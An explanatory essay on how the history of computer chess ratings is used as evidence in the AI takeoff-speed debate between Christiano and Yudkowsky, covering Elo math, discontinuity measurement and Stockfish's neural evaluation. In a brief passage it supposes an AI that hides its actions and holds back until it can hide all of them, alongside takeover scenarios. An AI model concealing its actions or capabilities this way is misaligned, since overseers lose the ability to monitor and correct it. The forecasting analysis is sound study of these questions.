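# The computer chess record as evidence in the AI takeoff debate

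## What is the takeoff debate, and what happened in computer chess?

AI researchers and forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagree about how long this period will last and how much warning there will be. Because no takeoff has yet been completed, they argue largely from other histories, such as the Industrial Revolution, the invention of nuclear weapons, the evolution of humans from apes, and computer chess. Chess programs played at about the level of a human beginner in the 1950s and overtook the best human players some forty to fifty years later. People who expect AI to advance gradually have cited this progress as evidence.

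### Slow and fast takeoff

The dispute took its present shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it before a large blog readership. Scott Alexander later summarised both positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with decades of separate inventions, each making the next ones possible, and no single moment at which the world changed. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

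The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradual side, and in 2018 he turned it into a testable prediction that world output will double over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. If output doubled over the four years from 2036 to 2039 and then doubled again in 2040, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, although the world economy would have quadrupled in five years. If growth instead stayed near 3% until the end of 2039 and output then doubled in 2040, the takeoff would be fast.

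*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" suggests a long stretch of calendar time, while the people who use the word mostly mean a smooth path, which might even reach powerful AI sooner. Other writers prefer "soft" and "hard". The *AI Takeoff* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades.

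Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a thing usually comes before the thing itself because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal. He concludes that weaker AI will have enormous effects before very powerful AI has even larger ones, and that everyone will see the larger ones coming.

Yudkowsky went through this argument almost line by line in the chat log of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He largely grants the first step and rejects the second. He points out that physicists had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before they had the first one that could, and the earlier pile produced no useful power. A forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He also doubts that the impact of weaker AI would show up in economic statistics. Regulators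 can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, and an AI that could hide most of its actions would have reason to hold back until it could hide all of them. He mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, and he is confident that no four-year doubling will come first.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replies that if money and benchmark scores are the wrong things to measure, Yudkowsky should name better ones, and Christiano will predict gradual progress in those too. Both men accept that some curves will look smooth in hindsight. Their main disagreement seems to be about whether those curves can be used to predict when something important is about to happen.

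The fast view rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is runaway growth in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) claims that such a process should either die out or run away, and that gradual growth would require an unlikely coincidence. Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on the path because he thought jumps and bottlenecks would make it impossible to calculate. His argument does not depend on a takeoff lasting only hours, and his *What I think if not why* (2008) allows that it would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

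The two positions are therefore closer in calendar time than their names suggest. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over within a decade, and Yudkowsky's fast one could last two years. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gives a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance. Neither man forecasts a takeoff as long as the forty-odd years that chess took, so the chess record matters to them mainly as evidence of whether ability rose steadily and whether observers could have seen the computers' victory coming.

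Even a few years' difference would matter a great deal for how to prepare. If takeoff is slow, warning signs appear before the worst danger. Researchers can test AI systems slightly below human ability and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to act. Many companies and states will shape the outcome, so it makes sense to build the capacity to influence policy. If takeoff is fast, most people may still think powerful AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Researchers have to work out how to make it safe beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may control what follows. But a slow takeoff is not obviously safer. One commenter whom Alexander quotes finds it more frightening in some ways, because the strategic situation could keep changing after plans are made, and because cruder AI systems could do fatal damage before more capable ones exist.

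### How Elo ratings work

Chess has something that most fields of AI lack, a single scale of ability on which both humans and machines have a place. The scale is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who devised it for the United States Chess Federation. If one player's rating is higher than another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

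expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For two equal players D is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should take about 64 points from a hundred games. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. A player who scores more than the formula predicts gains rating points, and one who scores less loses them, so over many games the ratings drift towards values that fit the results.

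A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent scores ten times as much as that opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten. Elo therefore measures the odds of beating someone, not how much a player knows about chess or how close their moves come to perfect play.

In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace puts the human range at about 800, the rating of a beginner, to 2882, the highest rating of any human player, which Magnus Carlsen first reached in May 2014. An average player is rated around 1500, and professional play starts at around 2200. Grace notes that Carlsen's peak is probably a little higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players now learn from them.

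The whole range is 2,082 points. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a beginner would score about one point against Carlsen in 160,000 games. Nobody plays those games, so the two ends of the scale are connected only by a long chain of players who each met opponents nearer their own strength. Because ratings depend on these connections, a rating holds only within the pool of players whose games produced it. If two pools rarely play each other, their rating scales can diverge, which becomes a problem once machines play mostly against other machines.

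### From beginner level to beyond the world champion

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. It searches through possible moves and replies (tree search) and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. It then plays the move that leads to the best position it can force.

Grace's account of how machines crossed the human range in chess starts with the Bernstein program of about 1957, which the Chess Programming Wiki, a reference site, describes as the first complete chess program. A graph in the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957, and Grace takes this to be the same program. If so, machines spent almost no time below the human range, because the first one that could play a whole game already played like a human beginner. Grace does not rely heavily on this, given the quality of the sources, but thinks it unlikely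 that machines spent decades below beginner level.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match under tournament conditions, which most people remember as the moment when machines passed humans. AI Impacts compares the best machine and human ratings instead, because a player can win a match against someone with a higher rating. By this measure, machines passed humans in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list. The highest human rating by then was Kasparov's 2851, and Carlsen's later peak was also below 2902. From 1957 to 2006 is 49 years.

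Even the 2006 date is uncertain, because Kasparov earned his rating against humans, while the Swedish list ranks computers, and the two scales may not match. Rybka led Kasparov by 51 points, which gives an expected score of 57% by the formula. If the Swedish ratings were 100 points too high that year, Rybka was still behind, and computers did not pass Kasparov's rating until a year or two later.

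Engines have kept improving since. The tester Stefan Pohl runs a continuously updated list, and on 5 December 2026 Pohl (2026) rated the engine Stockfish 19 at 3905 and the best development version of Stockfish at 3920. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 by convention and rates everything else relative to it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he holds that realistic human ratings stopped existing in engine chess once the engines became superhuman. Other lists use other reference points. Chessdom's *New record*, from about April 2025, reports that Stockfish had just reached 3707 on the list of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which uses the older Stockfish 13 as its benchmark. CCRL (2026), another group of testers, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February 2026, but for a variant of chess that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. The engines' lead over humans is certainly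 very large, but subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from any of these ratings would not measure it, because humans and top engines no longer play each other enough to fix its size.

### Forty years or forty-nine?

Writers on takeoff quote both "about forty years" and "about forty-nine years" for chess computers' climb through the human range. Both figures come from the same history but use different endpoints. A third calculation, which needs no end date, divides the width of the range, 2,082 Elo points, by a typical rate of progress. People often use 50 points a year for that rate, which gives about 42 years.

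| How the climb is measured | Length |
|---|---|
| From 800 in 1957 to the match win of 1997 | 40 years |
| From 800 to 2882 at 50 points a year | about 42 years |
| From 800 in 1957 to Rybka 1.2 in 2006 | 49 years |

The last two rows differ because 50 points a year is a little faster than the average between Grace's endpoints. Rising from 800 to 2902 is a gain of 2,102 points, or 43 points a year over 49 years. A rate of 50 or slightly more assumes that Deep Blue was already about as strong as Kasparov at his peak, which would be a gain of 2,051 points in 40 years, or 51 a year. The choice between 40 and 49 years is partly a judgement about how good Deep Blue was, and it makes very little difference to the takeoff debate.

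The starting point is much less certain. Grace could find no transparent source for any of the low early ratings, and Moravec gives none for his figure of 800. A 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* has a graph that shows some machine above 1000 in about 1950, but the graph also lacks a source and its labels are confusing. AI Impacts uses Moravec's figure because he seems more reliable than Coles, and because it makes the human range look narrower and Grace preferred to err in that direction. If Coles's figure is right, the climb to 2006 took at least 56 years.

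A simpler reason to doubt the Bernstein program's 1957 Elo rating is that the United States Chess Federation adopted Elo's system only in 1960, and the world federation in 1970. Somebody must have assigned the rating later. Regular yearly ratings for engines begin only with the Swedish list in the mid-1980s. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), the widely used chart from Our World in Data, combines the Swedish ratings with figures from the website Chess.com. Any points on such a chart for the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s must be later reconstructions.

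Ratings from before about 1980 are best read as guesses that could be off by several hundred points. Grace notes that people commonly rate the machines of the 1950s and 1960s anywhere from 800 to 1200, a spread equal to eight years of progress at 50 points a year. The early ratings are therefore too uncertain to establish the slope of the curve in its first two decades, or whether the whole climb took 42 years or 49. The claim that it took decades is much safer. For the climb to have taken less than twenty years, even with the earlier endpoint of 1997, the best machine must still have been below beginner level in 1977, and all the estimates Grace collected have machines reaching that level well before then.

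## Who has cited chess as evidence of gradual progress, and what do they infer from it?

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano have probably done the most to bring the chess record into the takeoff debate. Robin Hanson argued for gradual takeoff earlier, but does not seem to have used chess ratings as evidence.

People cite chess to support four claims: that computers took decades to progress through the range of human skill, that they improved without large jumps, that their improvement followed the growth of computing power, and that exponentially growing inputs produced only linear gains. They often group these claims together as "gradual progress", although the four have quite different consequences for takeoff.

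### Four claims about the climb

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long it takes to get from AI as capable as an ordinary person to AI as capable as Einstein, using chess as the main example. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and AI Impacts later put the figure at about 49 years. Go and poker looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Grace infers that if chess is representative, general AI will take some time to get from doing a minimum-wage job to doing AI research, and people will have years of warning.

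General AI might improve faster than any narrow program. Grace argues that it should not improve much faster if general ability consists of many narrow skills, each passing through the human range at a different time. This argument works if general ability is something like an average of those skills, but less well for a job that needs all of its skills at once, because a machine is of little use there until it has the last one. Yudkowsky has made this point about self-driving cars, arguing that one that can handle 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing.

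Grace gives two reasons the argument might not generalize. Board games are similar enough to one another that they could all be exceptions. Human brains may also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do, which gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Grace estimates the gain for brains very roughly. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Its correlation with intelligence is about 1/3, so a doubling should add about two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half the variation in chess performance, that comes to about 300 Elo points. Grace calls these correlations problematic but suggestive. If 300 is close to right, an AI that worked the way people do could gain five to ten times as much as a chess program from the same growth in hardware.

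The claim that progress was smooth is about the size of individual improvements. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that between 1984 and 2018 the best rating on the SSDF list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress. It singles out one jump, in 2008, which was worth four years. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace says that "discontinuity" here usually means one system doing much better than a previous one, so a sudden improvement while a single system is training counts only if the finished system is also far ahead.

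If AI in general advanced like this, each new system would be only somewhat better than the last, and people could see roughly what was coming by extending the trend. Progress could still be fast. An engine that gained 90 points every month would cross the whole human range in under two years without a jump. Christiano does not expect takeoff to last decades, so his argument depends much more on progress being smooth than on it taking a long time.

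Grace raised the hardware explanation of the climb in 2015 as a reason for doubt. Perhaps chess and Go programs improved mostly because computers got faster, while general AI will improve through better algorithms or more training data. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, published in mid-2021, Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to help settle the matter. He attributed engines' progress to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He was most interested in better software, because he wanted to know how much AI would improve once AI systems were doing a huge amount of AI research.

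If better hardware produced most of the progress in chess and chess is representative, the speed of takeoff depends largely on how fast companies can make and buy chips. AIs that write software would then make little difference until they could also speed up chip production. Progress could still jump, though, because a company can buy a lot of chips at once. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points, a laboratory that used a thousand times as much would gain about 500 points in one step.

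The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used chess ratings as an example of sharply diminishing returns to computing power. If AI in general works like this, each doubling of a system's resources brings the same gain, which makes runaway growth harder. Part of the effect comes from the Elo scale, on which each step of a given size multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. But at 50 points per doubling, it still takes 256 times the computing power to gain 400 points, which multiplies the odds by ten.

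Together, the hardware and diminishing-returns claims could explain why the climb was smooth and how long it took. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points, and computing power doubles every year. Ratings then rise in a straight line and take about 42 years to cross the human range. If computing power doubles every three months instead, ratings still rise in a straight line but cross the range in about ten years. On this account, the forty years mostly reflect how quickly computers were improving in the second half of the twentieth century. Applying the figure to modern AI requires knowing how quickly its inputs are growing.

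### The exchange of September 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the chess record on 20 and 21 September 2021, in an online chat that they later published with Cotra. They had been arguing about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky thought it was a sudden advance that should have surprised gradualists. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and that such rapid progress had been possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go".

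Christiano therefore turned to chess, where people had put in much more effort. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a mental picture of the graph of engine quality over time, and whether neural networks would show up on it as a noticeable jump.

Yudkowsky replied with a guess that the slope "jumps a bit for Deep Blue", then levels off, then jumps again for DeepMind's Alpha systems, the successors of AlphaGo. He added that DeepMind had been aiming for generality rather than strength, because chess was no longer an interesting problem. He did not think he had strong opinions about what the chess trend should look like, and he did not remember people saying it was breaking upwards.

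Christiano posted the SSDF list of engine ratings by year but did not say that it proved him right. He thought its last data point came from the first version of an engine with neural network evaluation, and that at least one more, from after programmers had refined the networks, was needed to see their real effect. He did not know how large that effect was.

This was a weak test of the two views. The Swedish testers rate programs running on ordinary computers and never rated Deep Blue or AlphaZero, so their ratings cannot directly confirm or refute either of the jumps Yudkowsky guessed at. The jump AI Impacts noticed in 2008 falls between the two. Even a perfectly straight line would not have been strong evidence against Yudkowsky, who had disclaimed a strong opinion. The exchange does give some support to Christiano's more modest point that chess, which had more work behind it than Go,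 had not produced a shock like AlphaGo. In Go, he eventually granted that AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky also questioned why anyone should expect smooth curves. Christiano's reason is roughly that people invest early in anything that is about to become valuable, so a weaker version arrives first. Yudkowsky pointed to financial markets, which were falling sharply that day over troubles at the Chinese property company Evergrande that he had read about several weeks earlier. If professional traders had not smoothed out that fall, he asked, why would investors smooth out the economic impact of AI, where there are fewer of them and it is harder to take part? Christiano replied that the market had fallen only 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings in and around Evergrande itself.

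### Is AI an innovation or an industry?

Later in the same chat, Yudkowsky suggested that they were disagreeing about whether general AI is more like an innovation or a performance metric across a large industry. Christiano agreed and used the distinction in his own argument. An innovation is a single new thing, such as the first aeroplane. An industry has many people improving many products, and its overall performance tends to move steadily.

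Christiano argues that innovations rarely have a big impact while they are new. They start small and become more like industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was important, and he thinks this is closely related to why so few people were working on aeroplanes. He described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as "an absolutely stereotypical industry" that was growing rapidly and becoming more predictable.

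Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would dismiss the atomic bomb too. He said somebody could surely draw a graph that made nuclear weapons look like business as usual, for instance by plotting destruction against the whole weapons industry's spending. Christiano agreed that the bomb was more extreme than almost any other technology, but thought it was still less extreme than what Yudkowsky expects from AI. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he estimated accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

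Chess engines partly fit the industry side, because the best rating each year reflects the work of many programmers and a steady supply of faster computers. But chess programs have never mattered much to the economy. Christiano himself said in the chat that the two of them should probably discuss only machine learning or "historical technologies with meaningful economic impacts", a limit that would exclude most of the chess record.

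It is also hard to say where an industry begins and ends. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many had worked on balloons and airships. Whether the Wright brothers made their breakthrough in a neglected field or a busy one depends on whether the balloonists count. The same problem arises with AI that does AI research, which one could treat as a new invention or as the latest product of a very large software industry. Christiano conceded that if AI systems got better at improving AI in the way AlphaZero got better at games, the improvement would be extremely fast. He does not expect this, because he thinks big jumps become much rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it.

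Yudkowsky said that he expects general AI to be different from earlier technologies, and that this is a large part of why he expects it to be a disaster. Christiano complained that this view seemed to make no short-term predictions. If Yudkowsky is right about the difference, neither a longer list of technologies that improved smoothly nor a better chess graph would help much in predicting how general AI will develop.

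### Did gradualists pick the smooth examples?

In his 2022 summary of the debate, Scott Alexander lists chess engines among Christiano's preferred comparisons, along with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, computers, ships and world GDP. Yudkowsky's are Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the evolution of humans from apes, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Alexander calls this trading of analogies "reference class tennis". AI can be compared with so many things that people can get whatever answer they want. The list may overstate Christiano's attachment to chess. He wrote in his prize offer that chess was not the most relevant domain to future AI, but he liked its long history and its clear, consistent measure of performance.

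Yudkowsky objects that people can also choose the measure afterwards. In the September chat, Christiano gave his figures for Go in "stones", the extra pieces a weaker player receives as a handicap. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had tried different measures in hindsight until one made events seem predictable, and he asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, which Yudkowsky accepted. Christiano added that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

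The writer Gwern made a related objection in a comment that Alexander quotes. The method behind earlier Go programs had stagnated, so although AlphaGo can be said to have continued the trend in their ratings, that trend would have stopped without a new method. Gwern thinks of progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, one for each method, and a trend lasts only as long as somebody keeps finding the next method. Alexander thought this was a good point but that it didn't refute Christiano's position, since progress could still be gradual and predictable. That seems right about the past, but Gwern's point matters more for forecasts, because extending the trend assumes that the next method will arrive on time.

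Gwern also argued that a smooth measure may not show when anything important will happen. Researchers could track how well language models predicted text, but nobody knew what score a model would need to be useful. This objection applies much less to chess. Elo ratings predict who will win, which is what people wanted to know about chess computers. Chess federations adopted the ratings to rank human players, so nobody invented the scale to make machine progress look smooth.

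The choice of chess is harder to defend. A commenter on Christiano's prize offer argued that an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress, and that the consistency of progress in chess looked like selection bias. In other problems, a single paper had cut the computing power needed by twenty orders of magnitude. The commenter thought the results were likely to be useless if Christiano had picked chess only because it was easy to measure.

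Christiano answered that he knew of very few such breakthroughs in problems that anyone had cared about beforehand, and he asked for examples. He agreed that board games offered an obvious simple thing to try, so progress started early. But he thought that having a single measure of performance mostly just made the data cleaner, and he offered to pay for similar studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers. He argued that people who learn facts about many fields will usually predict a new one better than people who dismiss each field as unrepresentative. He gave Yudkowsky much the same answer in the September chat, writing that the known examples of continuous change "aren't handpicked", because he and others had been looking at every example they could find, and almost nothing looked like the takeoff that Yudkowsky imagined.

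This defends the smoothness claim better than the duration claim. If somebody had found a trick in 1965 that took programs from beginner to champion within a year, there would be no forty-year record of computer chess to cite. Fields with decades of yearly measurements are bound to be ones where progress was slow enough to measure for decades, so a collection of them will make AI progress look slow even if nobody handpicked them. But a long record can easily contain large jumps, so if chess has few of them, the length of its record does not explain why.

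Yudkowsky and Christiano both said they wanted predictions made in advance, which avoid the problem of hindsight. According to Astral Codex Ten, they eventually found one disagreement, about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky thought an early win more likely than Christiano did. Alexander suggested updating "a little towards Eliezer" if an AI did win early. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

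Forecasters can now also measure the progress of general AI systems directly, so they need chess less. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. Testing the curves on separate data makes it harder to choose one that suits a preferred conclusion, although researchers still have to choose the measures. An accelerating curve can be smooth, so these results are compatible with Christiano's view. But they make it risky to assume that AI will keep gaining at a constant yearly rate, as people do when they divide the human range in chess by 50 points a year.

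## How smooth was the climb, and does the answer depend on the measure?

Whether chess programs improved smoothly depends on what counts as a jump. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018, and that result holds under most changes to the calculation. The years since 2018 are harder to judge because the best engines may be approaching perfect play and rating lists now show different rates of improvement.

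### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the exact rules for measuring a discontinuity. For each new data point, a researcher chooses the stretch of earlier data that best represents the trend at that time and decides whether it looks linear or exponential. The yearly rate is the average gain between the first and last points of that stretch, which is simpler than fitting a line through all of them. The researcher divides the progress since the previous data point by this rate to get a number of years, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

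AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" at ten years of progress and "large" at a hundred. Researchers can assess a point only if there are at least two earlier points. They also judge whether a jump is "robust", meaning a clear break with an established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data. Oddly, under these rules, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up in a single step has no discontinuity.

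Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity is a jump of 500 points above the trend. By the Elo formula, a program 500 points above the previous best should score about 95% against it. Among humans, 500 points separates a strong club player rated 2000 from a grandmaster rated 2500.

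At 50 points a year, a hundred-year discontinuity in chess would require a jump of 5,000 points, which is more than twice the human range and probably more than the whole distance from a beginner to perfect play. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events in the history of technology that produced robust jumps of over a century. Chess could hardly have produced one, however suddenly programmers made their discoveries, so the ten-year threshold is the informative one for chess.

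On the Swedish list, the top rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, a gain of 1,304 points in 23 years, or about 57 a year. It then rose 303 points in one year, reaching 3238 at the end of 2008. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 5.3 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is a little over four years. AI Impacts singled out this jump. The next largest, in 1999, was worth little more than one year.

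The result doesn't depend much on the choice of trend. If the trend starts in 1985 instead of 1984, the rate drops to 50 points a year and the 2008 jump grows to five years of progress. At Coles's estimate of about 40 points a year since 1960, the jump would equal six and a half years. The starting year affects the rate because the best rating rose by 196 points during 1985. The rules exclude that jump because there is no earlier data, but at the later rates it would have equaled two and a half to three years of progress.

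For the takeoff debate, the size of the jumps relative to the human range may matter more than the number of years of progress they represent. The biggest single-year gain on the list, 303 points in 2008, covered about 15% of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen. An engine with that advantage scores about 85% against its predecessor. That is a large improvement for anyone who plays or sells chess programs, but machines on this list never went from mediocre to superhuman in one step.

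### What happened in 2008

In 2008, the engine Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the Swedish list. At the same time, the testers moved some of their programs to a new computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time.

Subtracting 120 from 303 leaves 183 points for Rybka itself, or a little over three years of progress in one year. The discontinuity therefore shrinks from four years to about two. The new computer can't account for the whole jump, because two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, kept their hardware and also showed big jumps when Rybka 3 arrived. Grace points out that the Swedish jump exceeded theirs by roughly the 120 points expected from the new hardware.

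Even the 183 points may overstate the gain. The "Deep" versions of Rybka could use several processor cores, unlike some programs, so the new machine may have helped Rybka more than it helped the average program. The gain also depended on how much time the programs had. Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, put Rybka 3 only about 80 points ahead of the previous version in games with two hours for forty moves, a lead equal to a year and a half of normal progress.

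After the jump, the Swedish ratings stalled, with the leader at 3238 at the end of 2008 and 3241 five years later. Over the six years from 2007 to 2013, the gain still averaged 51 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. Grace, writing in 2013, concluded that progress had been smooth since the 1960s "except for the past five" years. The top rating then rose 52 points a year until 2018, so in hindsight the exception looks like several years of ordinary progress that came early.

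The testing may have caused part of the stall. Grace noticed that the top Swedish ratings fell as often as they rose in those years, though the best available play should not have got worse while the older programs still existed. A version of Rybka still topped the list at the end of 2012, and Komodo topped it at the end of 2013, while Grace describes a different engine, Houdini, as the top-rated program of the day.

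The other lists also had problems. All the top engines on the CEGT list dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012, even though the 2011 software was still available. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that some late jumps in its record probably came from experiments with the rating method. These adjustments are about as large as the biggest real improvement in the data. Rating lists are therefore much better evidence that there was no ten-year jump than they are for or against a two-year jump.

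### What a list of yearly leaders misses

The Swedish list includes only programs on home computers, so the finding of no large jump does not cover Deep Blue or AlphaZero, the two systems that surprised people most.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, avoids this gap in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. He uses a strong engine to examine the moves each machine played and a statistical model to convert the size of the machine's errors into an Elo rating. This puts special-purpose machines and home programs on one scale, even if they never played each other. Regan covers major events from 1978 to 2015 and finds that progress was steady, that gains flattened out over time, and that early estimated ratings were "basically right."

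This is useful support for the reconstructed ratings of the late 1970s and early 1980s, but it is too noisy to reveal any but very large jumps. The machine Belle comes out at 2180 in 1983, plus or minus 300 points, which is equivalent to six years of progress. Another machine, HiTech, comes out at 3085 from one match in 1989 and at 2445 from a championship the same year.

Year-end ratings also hide how quickly a gain arrived within a year. They would still reveal a jump equal to ten years of progress, because the new engine would still be far ahead in December. But an engine that gains 90 points overnight looks the same as one that gains them in monthly steps. This matters little for a technology that takes decades to develop, but a yearly table can't show whether AI could pass through an important range of ability in a few weeks.

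The clearest recent test came in September 2020, when the open-source engine Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. Programmers had developed this type of network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and made it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (Uski, 2020), posted shortly before the release, gives results from 49,862 games between the new version and Stockfish 11. The new version won 20,008 and lost 2,129, for a score of 68% and a lead of 130 Elo points. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that tests at Chess.com agreed.

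Converting this into years requires an earlier rate of improvement, and the sources differ on what it was. In January 2020 the Stockfish developers reported gaining 150 points in two years, or 75 a year. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions in short, long and very long games, and its ratings from early 2018 to early 2020 imply gains of 22 to 48 points a year. The table subtracts the seven and a half months between the two versions, or a full year for the Swedish list.

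| Source of the rating | Gain in points | Jump at 50 points a year | Jump at the source's own earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test games posted by Uski | 130 | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Computer Chess Index, short games | 168 | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |
| Computer Chess Index, long games | 105 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Computer Chess Index, very long games | 90 | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Swedish list, end of 2019 to end of 2020 | 44 | none | none |

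The estimates in the last column are rough because two years is a short time to establish a trend. Still, all of them are below four years, and the change on the Swedish list was smaller than an ordinary year's progress.

Christiano had wanted a data point from after programmers had refined the networks, and they had refined them considerably by the time Stockfish 14 came out in July 2021. On the index, Stockfish gained 251 points in short games, 173 in long ones and 123 in very long ones between versions 11 and 14. The whole change to neural evaluation put it between one and three and a half years ahead of a trend of 50 points a year.

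The jump can also be expressed as a gain in computing speed. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!*, Larry Kaufman (2020), a developer of the rival engine Komodo, guessed that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match its successor, and said he might check this later. If he was right, the new evaluation was worth between one and a half and two doublings of speed.

### Elo and its exponential

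All these calculations assume that an Elo point is a sensible unit of progress. Felten discusses that assumption in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, which he wrote soon after AlphaZero's debut in December 2017. Some readers had objected to his claim that chess programs improved only linearly, because they thought a straight line in Elo ratings meant exponential growth in quality.

Felten agrees that one can describe it that way. Take a player's Elo rating R and define a new rating

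X = 10^(R/400)

which he calls ExpElo. If two players have ratings X and Y on the new scale, the first player's expected score is X / (X + Y). This is the ordinary Elo formula rewritten, so the two systems predict the same result for every game. Elo predictions depend on the difference between two ratings and ExpElo predictions on their ratio.

The graphs look completely different, however. If an engine gains 50 Elo points a year, its ExpElo rating grows by 33% a year and doubles roughly every two and a half years. The gap between a beginner and the best human is 2,082 points in Elo and a factor of about 160,000 in ExpElo, though both figures imply the same expected results.

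Felten prefers Elo because chess players chose it, long before anyone was arguing about AI takeoff. The United States Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. He sees no reason to use a different scale for machines if people chose even steps in Elo to classify human skill. He uses this to support a broader argument about diminishing returns in self-improving AI.

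The federation's choice is only weak evidence that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in ability. Officials needed classes that produced reasonable pairings and prizes, and any scale with consistent odds would have worked for that.

A commenter, Sami Liedes, made the more basic objection that we can only rank players from worst to best. He said any number attached to that ranking is arbitrary, so it is misguided to treat the number's growth rate as evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that many other AI tasks have a natural measure, such as the fraction of images a system mislabels. Another commenter answered that error rates must level off as a system runs out of easy cases.

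Liedes slightly understates what chess results contain, since a 64% score shows more than which of two players is better. But he is right that nothing in the results makes 100 points at the bottom of the scale "the same amount" of intelligence as 100 points at the top. Grace had made a similar point in 2013. As computers keep doubling in speed, the number of positions a program examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating grows linearly, and any progress that is slowing by one measure is accelerating by another. She suggests that anyone predicting whether self-improvement will accelerate should measure output in the same terms as inputs.

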